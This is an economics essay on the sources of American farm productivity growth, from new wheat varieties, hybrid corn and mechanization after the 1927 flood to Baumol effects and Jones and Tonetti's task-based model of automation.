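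Farmers had to keep adapting to pests and disease just to stop wheat yields from falling. Hessian fly maggots suck the sap from young wheat, and farmers learned to avoid them by sowing later in the fall. In an eight-year trial at eight places in Illinois, wheat sown after the safe date yielded 29 percent more than wheat sown before it. But late sowing delayed the harvest, which exposed the crop to rust, a fungal disease. Then another insect, the grain midge, arrived from Canada, and the best defense against it was to harvest early. Farmers had to find varieties that could be sown late and still ripen early.

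Olmstead and Rhode then asked what yields would have been in 1909 if farmers had kept the varieties of 1839 and done nothing about the new threats. They used 1839 yields for the older wheat regions and cut actual yields by a third in the newer ones. They subtracted another 10 percent for insects and weeds, or 20 percent in the West, and then a regional allowance for disease. On the Great Plains, where farmers harvested 12 bushels an acre, the calculation is roughly

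$$12 \times 0.67 \times 0.80 \times 0.87 \approx 5.6 \text{ bushels}$$

Olmstead and Rhode treat 6.5 bushels as the minimum for commercial farming. By that standard, 28 percent of the country's wheat land would not have been worth planting.

Output rose from 0.316 bushels per hour in 1839 to 1.318 in 1909. Parker and Klein's formula, using the new yields, gives only 0.803 for 1909 if there had been no biological innovation, which therefore accounts for about half of the gain.

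This does not mean that machines produced only the other half. The same formula shows what happens if one removes the machines instead.

| Wheat farming in 1909 | Bushels per hour | Share of the gain since 1839 that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | 1.318 | None |
| Without biological innovation | 0.803 | 51 percent |
| Without the new machines | 0.372 | 94 percent |

The two losses add up to 145 percent because machines and biology multiplied each other's effects. A farmer who can harvest ten times as many acres gains ten times as much from an extra bushel per acre. Biology multiplied output per hour by 1.64 and everything else multiplied it by 2.54, so biology accounts for about 35 percent of the growth rate.

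The estimate depends heavily on the extreme assumption that farmers would have gone seventy years without changing a variety or a planting date. Olmstead and Rhode consider their loss figures conservative, and the evidence for some pests supports them, but the figures are still educated guesses. If yields had fallen only half as much as Olmstead and Rhode assume, biology would account for about a quarter of the gain in bushels per hour instead of half, which is still far more than economists used to think.

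Parker himself later gave more weight to biology. *Two Hidden Sources of Productivity Growth in American Agriculture, 1860-1930* (DeCanio and Parker, 1982) says that sustained growth in farm productivity depends largely on learning by scientists, who adapt plants and animals to local conditions, and by farmers, who work out how to use them. In *Creating Abundance*, Olmstead and Rhode extend the argument to corn, cotton, tobacco, fruit and livestock.

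This research also weakens the case that growth requires general-purpose technologies. Olmstead and Rhode compare the new wheats to the steam engine and electricity because the new varieties transformed where people grew wheat and how efficiently they grew it, but each variety improves only one crop, often in one climate. A long series of such narrow improvements is much closer to Harberger's "1001 different causes" than to a single broad technology.

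### Hybrid corn

From the 1930s, better seed did more than prevent losses. Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing selected lines, yielded more than the older varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to its spread in each state and in smaller crop districts:

$$P_t = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

$P_t$ is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year $t$. $K$ is the ceiling the share approaches, $b$ sets the speed, and $a$ sets the starting date. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about $4.4/b$ years, which is a little over four years if $b$ is 1 and almost nine if $b$ is 0.5. Griliches could therefore describe adoption in each area with three numbers and then ask why those numbers differed between areas.

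Griliches later attributed the spread of hybrid corn mainly to its growing yield advantage and the falling price of the seed. He explained the growth of fertilizer use similarly, as a delayed response to fertilizer's falling real price. Economists explain tractor adoption by much the same factors.

The contribution of machines is harder to isolate in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, because farmers were responding to several improving and increasingly affordable inputs at once, and yields were now rising quickly. In the Minnesota figures for 1950 to 1990, growth in land per worker and growth in output per acre contributed about equally to the rise in output per unit of labor. The figures cannot show how much of either would have happened without the other.

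### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the lower Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. In much of the area, white plantation owners relied on the cheap labor of Black sharecroppers and used incentives and force to keep them there. Many displaced workers ended up in refugee camps that local planters effectively controlled. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and some camps withheld food from those who refused to work. After the water receded, many Black families left for good.

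Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used this exodus to study what landowners do when they lose cheap labor. They followed 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970 and compared flooded counties with others in the same state that had looked similar beforehand. Their equation is

$$Y_{ct} = \beta_t F_c + \alpha_c + \alpha_{st} + \theta_t X_c + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

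$Y_{ct}$ is an outcome in county $c$ and year $t$, such as the value of farm machinery, and $F_c$ is the fraction of the county that flooded. $\alpha_c$ removes permanent differences between counties, and $\alpha_{st}$ removes statewide changes in state $s$ in year $t$. $X_c$ holds the county's characteristics before the flood, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta_t$ measures how far a fully flooded county had diverged from an unflooded one by year $t$.

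Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to unflooded counties, and it did not recover. In census records that trace individuals, Black residents of flooded counties were 13.9 percentage points more likely to leave their county, while white residents were not significantly more likely to do so.

Machinery in the flooded counties increased later. Its value had only returned to its earlier path by 1930, but by 1940 it was well above that in the comparison counties, and the gap kept growing until 1970. The difference in tractors grew slowly, from an estimated 0.01 extra tractors per farm in 1930 to 0.04 in 1940, 0.17 in 1954 and 0.62 in 1970. Farms in the flooded counties also became larger.

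The gap between flooded counties and others widened over time. If landowners had bought new equipment just to replace what the flood destroyed, the gap should have been largest soon after the flood and then closed as other counties replaced their own machines. Hornbeck and Naidu also tested whether counties near big rivers would have developed differently anyway, by comparing 171 counties close to other major southern rivers with 72 farther away. Without a flood, the counties near rivers did not lose Black residents or mechanize faster than the others.

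The evidence that scarce labor led to mechanization is therefore strong, but the evidence on productivity is weaker. Hornbeck and Naidu had no direct measure of output per farm worker, so they used the value of crops per resident. By 1940 it had risen about 45 percent more in flooded counties than in the others, which is plausible. By 1960 the estimate implies nearly six times as much, which is hard to attribute entirely to the departure of workers in the late 1920s. They acknowledge that other changes are harder to rule out in the later decades.

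Landowners do not seem to have gained from the change at first. Land values did not jump after the flood, and planters had tried hard to stop their workers from leaving. Planters bought machines because they had lost the workers who let them grow cotton more cheaply.

### The end of the Bracero program

The Bracero program brought Mexican workers to American farms under an agreement between the two governments. The United States ended it in 1964, excluding almost half a million workers, hoping to improve pay and employment for the remaining farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) measured how exposed each state was to the change and looked for an effect on wages and jobs.

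When braceros were excluded, employers adopted labor-saving technology and switched to crops that needed less labor. If farms had been unable to change their methods or crops, losing workers would have made the remaining ones more valuable, and wages should have risen most in the states that had relied most on braceros. Clemens and colleagues reject this predicted wage increase, and they cannot reject the possibility that the exclusion had no effect on farm wages or employment.

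The data were good enough to rule out the predicted increase, which makes this result more informative than a failure to find an effect in noisy data. It suggests that farms can mechanize quickly when they lose workers, provided that suitable machines or alternative crops are available.

Neither the flood nor the Bracero exclusion shows how much machines raised total factor productivity (TFP). Employers could have bought many of the same machines earlier but chose not to, presumably because hiring workers was cheaper. Replacing those workers with machines would raise output per worker but might not raise TFP.

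### Why poor countries use fewer farm machines

Countries differ much more than southern counties do. *Technology Adoption, Capital Deepening, and International Productivity Differences* (Chen 2017) compares the United States with the poorest fifth of a sample of countries, which includes India, Kenya and Malawi. American farm workers have 165 times as much capital each as farm workers in those countries, while American workers outside farming have about 10 times as much as their counterparts.

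Chen's explanation is a model in which farmers choose between a labor-intensive traditional technology and a capital-intensive modern one with higher TFP. As a simplified example, suppose the traditional method needs 10 days of work and 10 dollars of equipment per tonne of grain, and the modern method needs 2 days and 50 dollars. At a wage of 2 dollars a day, the traditional method costs 30 dollars and the modern one 54. At 10 dollars a day, the costs are 110 and 70. Farmers switch when the wage passes 5 dollars. As an economy grows, wages rise and machines become cheaper, so more farmers switch.

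Chen set the model's parameters so that it reproduced American farming from 1900 to 2000, including the spread of machinery. Chen then gave the model the general conditions of the poorest countries: their overall productivity and barriers to investment, both estimated from outside agriculture, and their supplies of land and labor. These conditions alone explain about two-thirds of the gap with the United States in farm capital and farm labor productivity. This result depends on including a choice of technology, without which the model wrongly predicts that farms in poor countries would have more capital relative to output than American farms.

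Land rights explain part of the rest. In many poor countries farmers have no formal title to their land and cannot easily rent or sell it, so farms stay too small for machines to be profitable. With this restriction added, the model explains almost all of the gap in capital. The share of the productivity gap it explains rises only from two-thirds to 72 percent, so land rights matter less in this model than the general state of the economy.

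The model can't fully separate the effect of machines from that of other modern inputs. Chen fit its parameters to a century in which American farmers also adopted hybrid seed, fertilizer and pesticides, so its "modern technology" probably includes some of their effects. The quality of machines matters too. Chen cites work by Caunedo and Keller that attributes 40 percent of the farm productivity gap between rich and middle-income countries to differences in the quality of farm capital.

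In Chen's account, farms mechanize mostly because productivity growth across the whole economy raises wages and lowers the price of equipment. The model takes economy-wide productivity as given, so that growth could come from general-purpose technologies or from many unrelated inventions.

### Adopting machines and inventing new ones

The flood, the Bracero exclusion and Chen's model all suggest that the cost of labor was a major cause of mechanization. This fits the earlier evidence on reapers and tractors, which also spread faster where or when wages were high. These findings concern adoption, but productivity growth over many decades also needs a continuing supply of better machines.

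Comparisons between places are poorly suited to explaining the supply of new machines. When a company invents a better cotton picker, farmers in both flooded and unflooded counties can buy it. In Hornbeck and Naidu's equation, the term $\alpha_{st}$ removes any gain from the invention that is common to all counties in a state. The method is reliable because it excludes such common changes, but over a century they may be the largest source of growth. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was probably too small to encourage the invention of new machines.

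Parker and Klein's calculation includes inventions that reached the whole country, but it compares only 1839 and 1909, so it can't show whether output per hour in wheat grew steadily or in a few bursts. In Chen's model, switching technologies raises the level of productivity, but this growth ends once every farmer has switched. Later growth has to come from further improvements in technology, which the model does not explain.

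## How much farm productivity added to national growth

Pardey and Alston use a weighted average to calculate how much farm productivity adds to national growth:

$$g_U = s_F \, g_F + (1 - s_F) \, g_N$$

Here $g_U$ is TFP growth in American private business as a whole, $g_F$ and $g_N$ are TFP growth on and off farms, and $s_F$ is farming's share of all inputs. Farm TFP grew by 1.83 percent a year from 1950 to 2007. That rate adds 0.27 percentage points a year to national growth when farming's share is 15 percent, but less than 0.02 points when it is 1 percent.

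The right weight for farm productivity growth in national growth depends on how productivity is measured. Farm TFP usually counts purchased materials as inputs, so its weight should be farm sales divided by GDP, a rule named after the economist Evsey Domar. Suppose farms buy $100 of materials and sell $200 of crops, adding $100 to GDP. A 1 percent rise in TFP yields $2 of extra crops from the same inputs, or 2 percent of what farms add to GDP. For labor productivity, Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group weights each sector by its share of hours worked.

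Between 1900 and 1910, farming produced 15.0 percent of GDP with 33.5 percent of the labor force, so weighting its productivity growth by its share of labor instead of GDP could more than double its calculated contribution to national growth. Between 2000 and 2007, the shares were 1.0 and 1.4 percent, so the contribution is small under any reasonable weight.

### Faster growth in a smaller sector

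Farming's share of American GDP fell from 17.4 percent in 1910 to 0.8 percent in 2018, as the rest of the economy grew much faster.

Farm productivity growth added little to national growth when farming was still a large part of the economy. From 1900 to 1910, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.14 percent a year outside farming but by only 0.02 percent on farms. The national rate was 0.86 percent, so farming lowered it by more than a quarter of a percentage point. From 1910 to 1950, farm TFP grew by 0.83 percent a year, still less than half the non-farm rate of 1.93 percent.

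After 1950 the order reversed, and TFP grew faster on farms (1.83 percent a year) than elsewhere (1.13 percent). But farming's average share of GDP fell from 10.2 percent before 1950 to 2.4 percent afterward. Weighted by that share, farm TFP's contribution to national growth fell from about 0.08 points a year to 0.04, even though its growth rate more than doubled. Its largest contribution in any decade of the century was about 0.13 points a year, in the 1930s.

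### Why farming's share shrank

As people grow richer, they buy only a little more food, so the share of income they spend on it falls, a pattern called Engel's law. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White 2012) uses an income elasticity of 0.2, in line with USDA estimates, which means that a 10 percent rise in income raises food purchases by about 2 percent. If incomes double, purchases rise by only 15 percent. At unchanged prices, a household that had spent 15 percent of its income on food would then spend less than 9 percent.

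However, food prices fell. When farmers learn to grow grain more cheaply, competition lowers its price, but people do not eat much more. If the price of food halves, farms may earn little more than half as much. Steckel and White point out that, paradoxically, raising farm productivity reduced farming's share of national output.

The economist William Baumol generalized the effect of prices in the 1960s. If people want the products of different sectors in fairly fixed proportions, the sectors where productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending and work. National growth then slows toward the rate of those sectors.

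Suppose people buy one loaf of bread with every haircut, and each at first takes an hour of work. Baking productivity grows by 3 percent a year, while barbers never get faster.

| Year | Share of work in baking | National productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% a year |
| 50 | 19% | 0.6% a year |
| 100 | 5% | 0.15% a year |

Bakers' productivity grows as fast in year 100 as in year 0, but by then nearly everyone works as a barber. If baking had improved faster, it would have stopped mattering to national growth sooner. The result would be different if people could easily substitute cheap bread for haircuts, because spending could then move toward baking. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to tasks, with slowly improving "weak links" in place of slow sectors.

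In *Engel versus Baumol*, Dennis and Iscan (2009) used two centuries of American data to estimate how much rising incomes, differences in productivity growth, and differences in capital per worker each contributed to the movement of labor out of farming. Rising incomes, which reduce the share of spending that goes to food (Engel's law), seem to account for almost all of the movement until the 1950s, after which differences in productivity growth become a key cause. So for most of this history, farming would have shrunk even if its productivity had grown no faster than productivity in other sectors.

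For the postwar period, *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* finds that income matters most in explaining shifts between sectors if sectors are defined as categories of final spending, and that prices matter more if sectors are defined as the industries that add the value. A restaurant meal, for example, is food in a household's budget, but cooks and waiters, who are service workers, add much of its value. In İşcan's (2009) model in *Engel and Baumol*, income and prices together account for about two-thirds of the movement of American labor into services, leaving the rest unexplained.

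### The workers who left

A weighted average with fixed shares leaves out the effect of workers changing sectors. Suppose 30 of an economy's 100 workers farm and produce 1,000 dollars each, while the other 70 produce 2,000 dollars each, for a total of 170,000 dollars. Machines then let 20 farmers grow the crops that 30 grew before. The other 10 take jobs outside farming and produce 2,000 dollars each, so total output rises by 12 percent, to 190,000 dollars.

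The weighted average explains about 9 points of this gain, because output per farm worker rose by 50 percent in a sector that made up 18 percent of the economy. The other 3 points come from the move itself, since the ten workers now produce 2,000 dollars each instead of the 1,500 they could have produced on a mechanized farm. (This ignores the cost of the machines and of equipment for the new jobs.)

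If the ten workers find no other jobs, total output stays at 170,000 and the country gains only their free time. This is a real possibility. *Structural Change and Jobless Development*, which covers 48 mostly developing economies from 1990 to 2018, finds that the share of people with any job tends to fall as the share working in farming falls.

The American figures are consistent with a gain from workers moving out of farming. The table compares actual TFP growth in private business with the GDP-weighted average of farm and non-farm TFP growth, calculated from Pardey and Alston's figures.

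| Period | Fall in farming's share of labor since the previous period | Weighted average | Actual national TFP growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 5.1 points | 1.36% | 1.68% | 0.32 |
| 1960–1970 | 4.2 points | 1.76% | 2.05% | 0.29 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.5 points | 0.92% | 0.96% | 0.04 |
| 1980–1990 | 1.4 points | 0.58% | 0.75% | 0.17 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.0 points | 0.97% | 1.04% | 0.07 |
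| 2000–2007 | 0.3 points | 1.39% | 1.42% | 0.03 |

In the 1960s, national TFP grew faster than both farm TFP (1.69 percent) and non-farm TFP (1.76 percent), so its growth can't be just an average of the two. Either something else added to growth or the series don't quite match. Workers leaving farming for other sectors is a plausible explanation, because the gap between national growth and the sector average was largest in the 1950s and 1960s, when farming's share of labor was falling fastest. The 1970s and 1980s fit this explanation less well.

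The size of the effect is also plausible. In the 1950s, farming used 10.8 percent of labor to produce 4.8 percent of GDP, so output per worker was only about 42 percent of that in the rest of the economy. If workers who left farming went from the average output in farming to the average elsewhere, moving half a percent of the national workforce each year would add about 0.3 percent a year to national output.

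This is only a rough check. Differences in education and equipment explain some of the gap in output per worker, so a farmer who moved to town would not have produced as much as the average worker there. The farm and national figures also come from different sources. Doubling farming's weight to allow for purchased materials would remove about 0.1 points of the difference in the 1950s. Even so, the movement of workers may have added more to national growth in those two decades than farm TFP did directly, since farm TFP contributed 0.11 and 0.05 points a year when weighted by farming's share of GDP.

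Farm machines caused only part of that movement, since rising wages in other industries also drew workers off farms. Steckel and White emphasize the role of machines. They argue that growth accountants such as Edward Denison saw the movement of workers off farms as a source of growth but missed the farm technology that made it possible.

Evidence from Brazil shows that non-farm jobs can draw workers off farms before the farms mechanize. *The Origins of Structural Transformation* (Caunedo, Felix and Manysheva, 2025) studies the local effects of large non-farm companies opening between 1986 and 2017. After these openings, local wages rose and stayed higher, workers left farming, and the remaining farms became larger and more mechanized.

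### Better equipment as a cause of the move

Caunedo and Keller (2023), in *Capital Embodied Structural Change*, estimate how much of the movement between sectors came from better equipment. They measure improvement by how fast the quality-adjusted price of new equipment falls relative to the price of consumer goods. A drop in this relative price means that forgoing the same amount of consumption buys more capable equipment. Between 1948 and 2020, it fell by 1.5 percent a year for farm equipment, faster for manufacturing equipment, and by more than 4 percent a year for equipment used in services.

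Farm equipment improved the most slowly, but farms could more easily substitute it for workers. Caunedo and Keller estimate an elasticity of substitution between machines and workers of 1.23 in farming, 0.84 in manufacturing and 0.74 in services. An elasticity above one means that cheaper machines replace so much labor that machines' share of costs rises. In manufacturing and services, where the elasticity is below one, that share falls. Cheaper equipment could therefore lower the price of food relative to manufactured goods, and because people bought only a little more food in response, fewer workers were needed to grow it.

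Caunedo and Keller put these numbers into a model of the American economy and removed differences between sectors in how fast labor itself became more productive. With only the equipment effect left, farming's share of employment in the model still fell by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 in their data. They conclude that better equipment can account for the entire movement out of farming, but only 27 percent of the movement into services. If the share of income going to capital follows its historical path instead of responding to equipment prices, better equipment accounts for 60 percent of the movement out of farming.

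Machines may not explain everything. The model leaves out Engel's law, which Dennis and Iscan found to be the main force until the 1950s. The 4.1-point decline is also much smaller than the one in Pardey and Alston's figures, where farming's share of labor fell from 15.9 percent in the 1940s to 1.4 percent in 2000–2007.

In Caunedo and Keller's model, farming's share fell by 5.0 points when equipment improved only on farms and by 4.1 points when it improved only in services. These effects overlap, so the result is evidence that better equipment somewhere in the economy contributed to the decline, but not that tractors in particular did.

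Other estimates vary widely. In conference slides, Caunedo (2023) attributes between 35 and 90 percent of the movement out of farming to better equipment. Alvarez-Cuadrado, Long and Poschke agree that differences in how easily sectors can replace labor with capital contributed substantially. In *Sectoral Technology and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi also estimate how easily each sector can make this substitution, but they find that differences in the growth of labor's own productivity were the dominant force.

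### What the tractor was worth in 1954

Steckel and White asked more directly how much poorer the United States would have been in 1954 without the tractor. In their scenario, farmers lose all engine-powered field machinery, including combines and mechanical pickers, and return to the horses and mules of 1910, but keep the seeds, fertilizer and crop yields of 1954.

Steckel and White first had to find enough land to feed the horses. At the 1910 ratio, 100 acres of crops required about seven animals, which ate the produce of 22 acres. Feeding them all would have raised the cropland needed from 329 million acres to about 430 million, more than the United States had available. Steckel and White therefore assumed that the country would give up most crop exports, add nothing to stored surpluses, and buy slightly less food because people would be poorer. These assumptions reduced the requirement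 to 382 million acres.

At the 1910 ratio of workers to land, that acreage needed 14.4 million farm workers. The actual number in 1954 was equivalent to 5.98 million full-time workers. The extra 8.4 million would have had to come from other industries, where the average wage was 1.65 dollars an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, their work was worth

$$8.42 \text{ million} \times 2{,}000 \times 1.65 \approx 27.8 \text{ billion dollars}$$

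Exports, stored crops and pasture added $1.8 billion, and tractor fuel cost $0.4 billion. The total was $29.2 billion, or 8.0 percent of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP. Using the crops of 1909 instead of those of 1954 raises the figure to 8.6 percent.

A gain of 8 percent of GNP over the 44 years from 1910 to 1954 is about 0.19 percentage points of growth a year. Real output per person doubled over that period, so the tractor would account for about 12 percent of the increase. The tractor's contribution is more than twice the direct contribution of all farm TFP between 1910 and 1950, mainly because Steckel and White value the workers released from farming at what they could earn elsewhere.

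Such an estimate depends on what would have replaced the missing technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel put the value of American railroads in 1890 at only about 1 percent of national income, because canals and rivers could have carried much of the freight. Steckel and White assume that horse farming would have needed as many workers per acre in 1954 as in 1910. But without tractors, four decades of rising wages would have given inventors good reason to look for other ways to save labor, and the country could have imported more food. Steckel and White reply that labor had long been scarce in America, so horse farming was already about as mechanized as it could be.

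Their method also credits the tractor with labor savings that had other causes. They divide all farm workers, including those who looked after cows and chickens, by acres of crops. If electric milking machines reduced the number of workers, the calculation counts that as a benefit of the tractor.

Olmstead and Rhode reached a much lower figure using farm studies from the 1930s and 1940s. They estimated that mechanization had saved labor equivalent to 850,000 workers by 1944, a tenth of Steckel and White's number. Valued at the same hourly wage, that labor was worth less than 1 percent of 1954 GNP. But the estimate covers mainly field work, and tractors were still spreading in 1944.

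The estimate also depends on the assumed wage. If the returning workers had been producing only half as much in their other jobs as Steckel and White assume, the gain would be about 4 percent of GNP. But the estimate also omits some benefits, such as being able to plant and harvest at better times. Crediting tractors with a third of the rise in corn yields increases it to 8.5 percent. The tractor probably raised national output by several percent, but a figure of 8.0 percent is far too precise for the evidence available.

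### Growth in one sector after another

Even the highest of these estimates describes a one-time rise in the level of output, not a lasting increase in its growth rate, because eight million workers could leave farming only once. Replacing every remaining farm worker with machines in 2000–2007 would have released 1.4 percent of the labor force, compared with about a third a century earlier.

By Baumol's argument, other successful sectors will probably meet the same limit if demand for their products grows as slowly as demand for food. To keep growing at the same rate, a country then needs productivity gains in the sectors where people now work and spend, and later in whichever sectors replace those. A general-purpose technology could supply these gains. The internal combustion engine, for example, powered both tractors on farms and trucks for the industries that hired former farm workers.

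Separate inventions could raise national productivity as much as a general-purpose technology. Suppose an economy has ten sectors of equal size, and productivity grows by 2 percent a year in each. National productivity grows by 2 percent a year whether one technology improves all ten sectors or ten unrelated inventions improve one each. A general-purpose technology has the advantage that it may already be in use in the sectors that are expanding, while separate inventions have to keep appearing in those sectors.

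Even a widely used technology would add less and less to national growth if it transformed factories but did little for hospitals, schools and restaurants, and spending moved toward those services. In Caunedo and Keller's model, labor's own productivity grew by about 4 percent a year in farming and manufacturing but by 2 percent in services, even though service industries had the fastest-improving equipment.

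## Farming and software compared task by task

As farming shrank, national growth came to depend on the sectors where people worked instead. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning inside a sector. They divide the work of farming, software and American private business as a whole into tasks, and estimate how much TFP growth depended on machines taking over more of those tasks. The figures below come from the preliminary version of March 2026.

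"Software" here means the publishing industries, the statistical category that includes companies that write software. Farming is therefore being compared with the makers of software, not with the banks, shops and hospitals that use it. Productivity gains among those users are included in the private business figures, where they are mixed with gains from every other kind of machine.

### Essential tasks

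The model builds on an idea that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The space shuttle Challenger partly inspired him, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. One bad seal was enough to destroy the shuttle, however good the other parts were. Economists call such essential parts or tasks weak links.

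In Jones and Tonetti's version, a sector's output is

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\, di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} \qquad Y_i = \psi_{k,i}\, K_i + \psi_{\ell,i}\, L_i$$

$Y_i$ is how much of task $i$ gets done, and $\alpha_i$ is the task's importance. A unit of capital can do $\psi_{k,i}$ of the task and a unit of labor $\psi_{\ell,i}$. $Z$ covers anything else that raises output, such as better products. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0.3, so no task can easily replace another.

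Suppose a farm has two equally important tasks, planting and harvesting, and produces 100 tonnes. If it doubles only its harvesting capacity, the formula gives about 125 tonnes. Ten times the harvesting capacity gives 134, and no increase gives more than 135. To reach 200, the farm has to double its capacity for both tasks. Jones and Tonetti use the same formula to argue that even fully automating software would add little to GDP.

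A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Within a single task, capital and labor are perfect substitutes, so each task goes to whichever does it more cheaply. Automation is the switch from labor to capital. The list of tasks never changes. Farmers have always had to till the soil, and the hoe, the ox-drawn plow and the satellite-guided tractor are different ways of doing it. Draft animals are capital, so replacing a horse with a tractor counts as better capital on an already automated task, not as automation.

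### Why the switch itself adds no growth

Suppose threshing a bushel of wheat costs 10 cents by hand and 20 cents by machine. The cost by hand stays the same, while the cost by machine falls by 4 percent a year. After 17 years the two costs are equal, and the farmer switches to the machine. The switch saves nothing at first, but the machine's cost falls to 6.6 cents over the next ten years and to 2.9 cents over thirty. The farmer's savings come from the machine's improvement after the switch.

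The share of growth due to automation therefore depends on how automation is defined. The share is zero if only the moment of switching counts, but it can be most of growth if all the later improvement of the machine counts too. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. Google added little in its first year and a great deal afterward, and economists can credit the later growth to either a new company or an existing one.

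The immediate gain from adopting a machine is zero only if costs change smoothly. When a new machine is already much cheaper than hand labor, users gain immediately. Farmers who had to wait until they had enough credit or land to buy a profitable machine also gained as soon as they bought it, but the model leaves out such delays.

### Growth from people and from machines

The central equation splits TFP growth into two parts:

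$$g_{TFP} = \underbrace{(g_Z + g_\ell)}_{\text{baseline}} + s_K\,(g_k - g_\ell)$$

Here $g_\ell$ is how fast people get better at the tasks they do, $g_k$ is how fast machines get better at theirs, and $g_Z$ is growth from everything else. The baseline is what the sector would achieve if machines improved only as fast as people. Machines' faster improvement adds to this in proportion to capital's share of income, $s_K$, which measures how much of production benefits. The results, in percent a year, are

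- **Farming, 1950–2021:** 1.5 + 0.57 × 3.2 = 3.3
- **Software, 1987–2017:** 0.0 + 0.47 × 3.8 = 1.8
- **Private business, 1950–2023:** −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.2

By these figures, the faster improvement of machines accounts for all TFP growth in software and private business, but only a little over half in farming.

Nobody can directly observe how fast people improve at a task, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from labor-augmenting productivity. This is output per unit of labor, adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, and on farms it grew by 4.4 percent a year. Some of that growth came from automation, which lets the same workforce concentrate on fewer tasks. If ten workers do ten tasks and machines take over one, each of the nine remaining tasks gets 11 percent more labor.

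In the model, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks raises labor-augmenting productivity by $1/(1-\sigma)$ percent, or 1.43 percent. Machines took over about 2 percent of the remaining farm tasks each year. Subtracting automation's contribution (1.43 × 2.0) from 4.4 percent leaves a baseline of about 1.5 percent. The rest of TFP growth must come from machines improving faster than people. In software, the automation rate was 3.2 percent a year, and the same calculation leaves nothing for the baseline.

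The baseline is a maximum, and the machines' lead over people is a minimum. Both limits assume that newly automated tasks had used at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks people kept. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Cotton is a partial counterexample, because picking needed a large workforce, yet some growers were plowing with tractors long before a machine could do the picking. If such cases were common, the true baseline could be higher than the stated maximum.

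### Two figures for farm TFP

The 3.3 percent for farming is more than twice the 1.40 percent a year in the USDA series for 1948 to 2023, although Jones and Tonetti use USDA data. The likely reason is a difference in definition. USDA counts purchased materials as inputs, while Jones and Tonetti measure value added, which is output minus those purchases. The same improvement is a larger percentage of this smaller amount:

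$$g_{TFP}^{\text{value added}} \approx \frac{g_{TFP}^{\text{all output}}}{\text{value added} / \text{sales}}$$

Value added would have to average about 42 cents per dollar of farm sales for 1.4 percent to become 3.3 percent. That is plausible for an industry that buys so much from other industries, so the definition could explain nearly all of the gap.

Jones and Tonetti measure both sectors on a value-added basis, so the value-added figure is the right one for comparing farming with software. On that basis, farm TFP grew faster than software TFP, and over a much longer period.

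### What if automation had stopped?

Jones and Tonetti measure the long-run importance of automation by imagining that machines took over no more tasks after a certain year. The machines already in use keep improving at their historical rate, and so does everything else.

Growth slows in this scenario because capital's share of income falls. Two forces normally act on that share. Automation raises it by giving machines more to do. Better machines lower it, because a task that becomes very cheap takes up less of total spending when the other tasks are still essential. Without further automation, only the second force remains, and rapid improvement in machines affects less and less of production. The share in the scenario, $s^{*}_K$, follows

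$$\frac{s^{*}_{K}}{1-s^{*}_{K}} \le \frac{s_{K}}{1-s_{K}}\; \exp\left(-\int_0^t \frac{x_\tau}{s_{K,\tau}}\, d\tau\right)$$

where $x$ is the automation rate. Capital's actual share in farming was 65.5 percent in 2021, a ratio to labor's share of 1.9. With an average automation rate of 2 percent and an average capital share of 0.57, the exponential term over 71 years is about 0.08. That lowers the ratio to 0.16 and capital's share to about 14 percent. Jones and Tonetti's exact calculation gives 12.7 percent.

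| | Farming | Software | Private business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation stops in | 1950 | 1987 | 1950 |
| Capital's share in the final year, actual | 65.5% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| Capital's share without further automation (at most) | 12.7% | 10.2% | About 0% |
| TFP growth lost, points a year (at least) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of TFP growth lost (at least) | 28% | 50% | 87% |

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for the low figure in farming. Capital's share is very high there, so it has further to fall before it nears zero, and machines' lead over people is 3.2 points a year, smaller than in the other sectors.

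A third reason is that farming had a higher baseline, with growth of 1.5 percent a year from sources other than automation, compared with −0.1 percent in private business. Stopping automation lowers growth by almost as many percentage points in farming as in private business, but the loss is a smaller share of farming's total growth. With the private business baseline, farm TFP would have grown by about 1.7 percent a year, and a loss of 0.9 points would be just over half of that.

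The starting dates also affect the comparison. By 1950, the reaper and thresher had long since replaced hand work and tractors supplied 88 percent of farm pulling power, so the 28 percent leaves out most of what people usually mean by farm mechanization. Jones and Tonetti point out that an earlier freeze leaves more time for losses to build up. Farming had 71 years and software only 30, so comparing both from 1987 would probably widen the difference between them.

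The scenario also assumes that inventors would have carried on as before, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted. If machines had been unable to take over new tasks, more inventors might have worked on tools that make people better at the old ones, and the loss would have been smaller.

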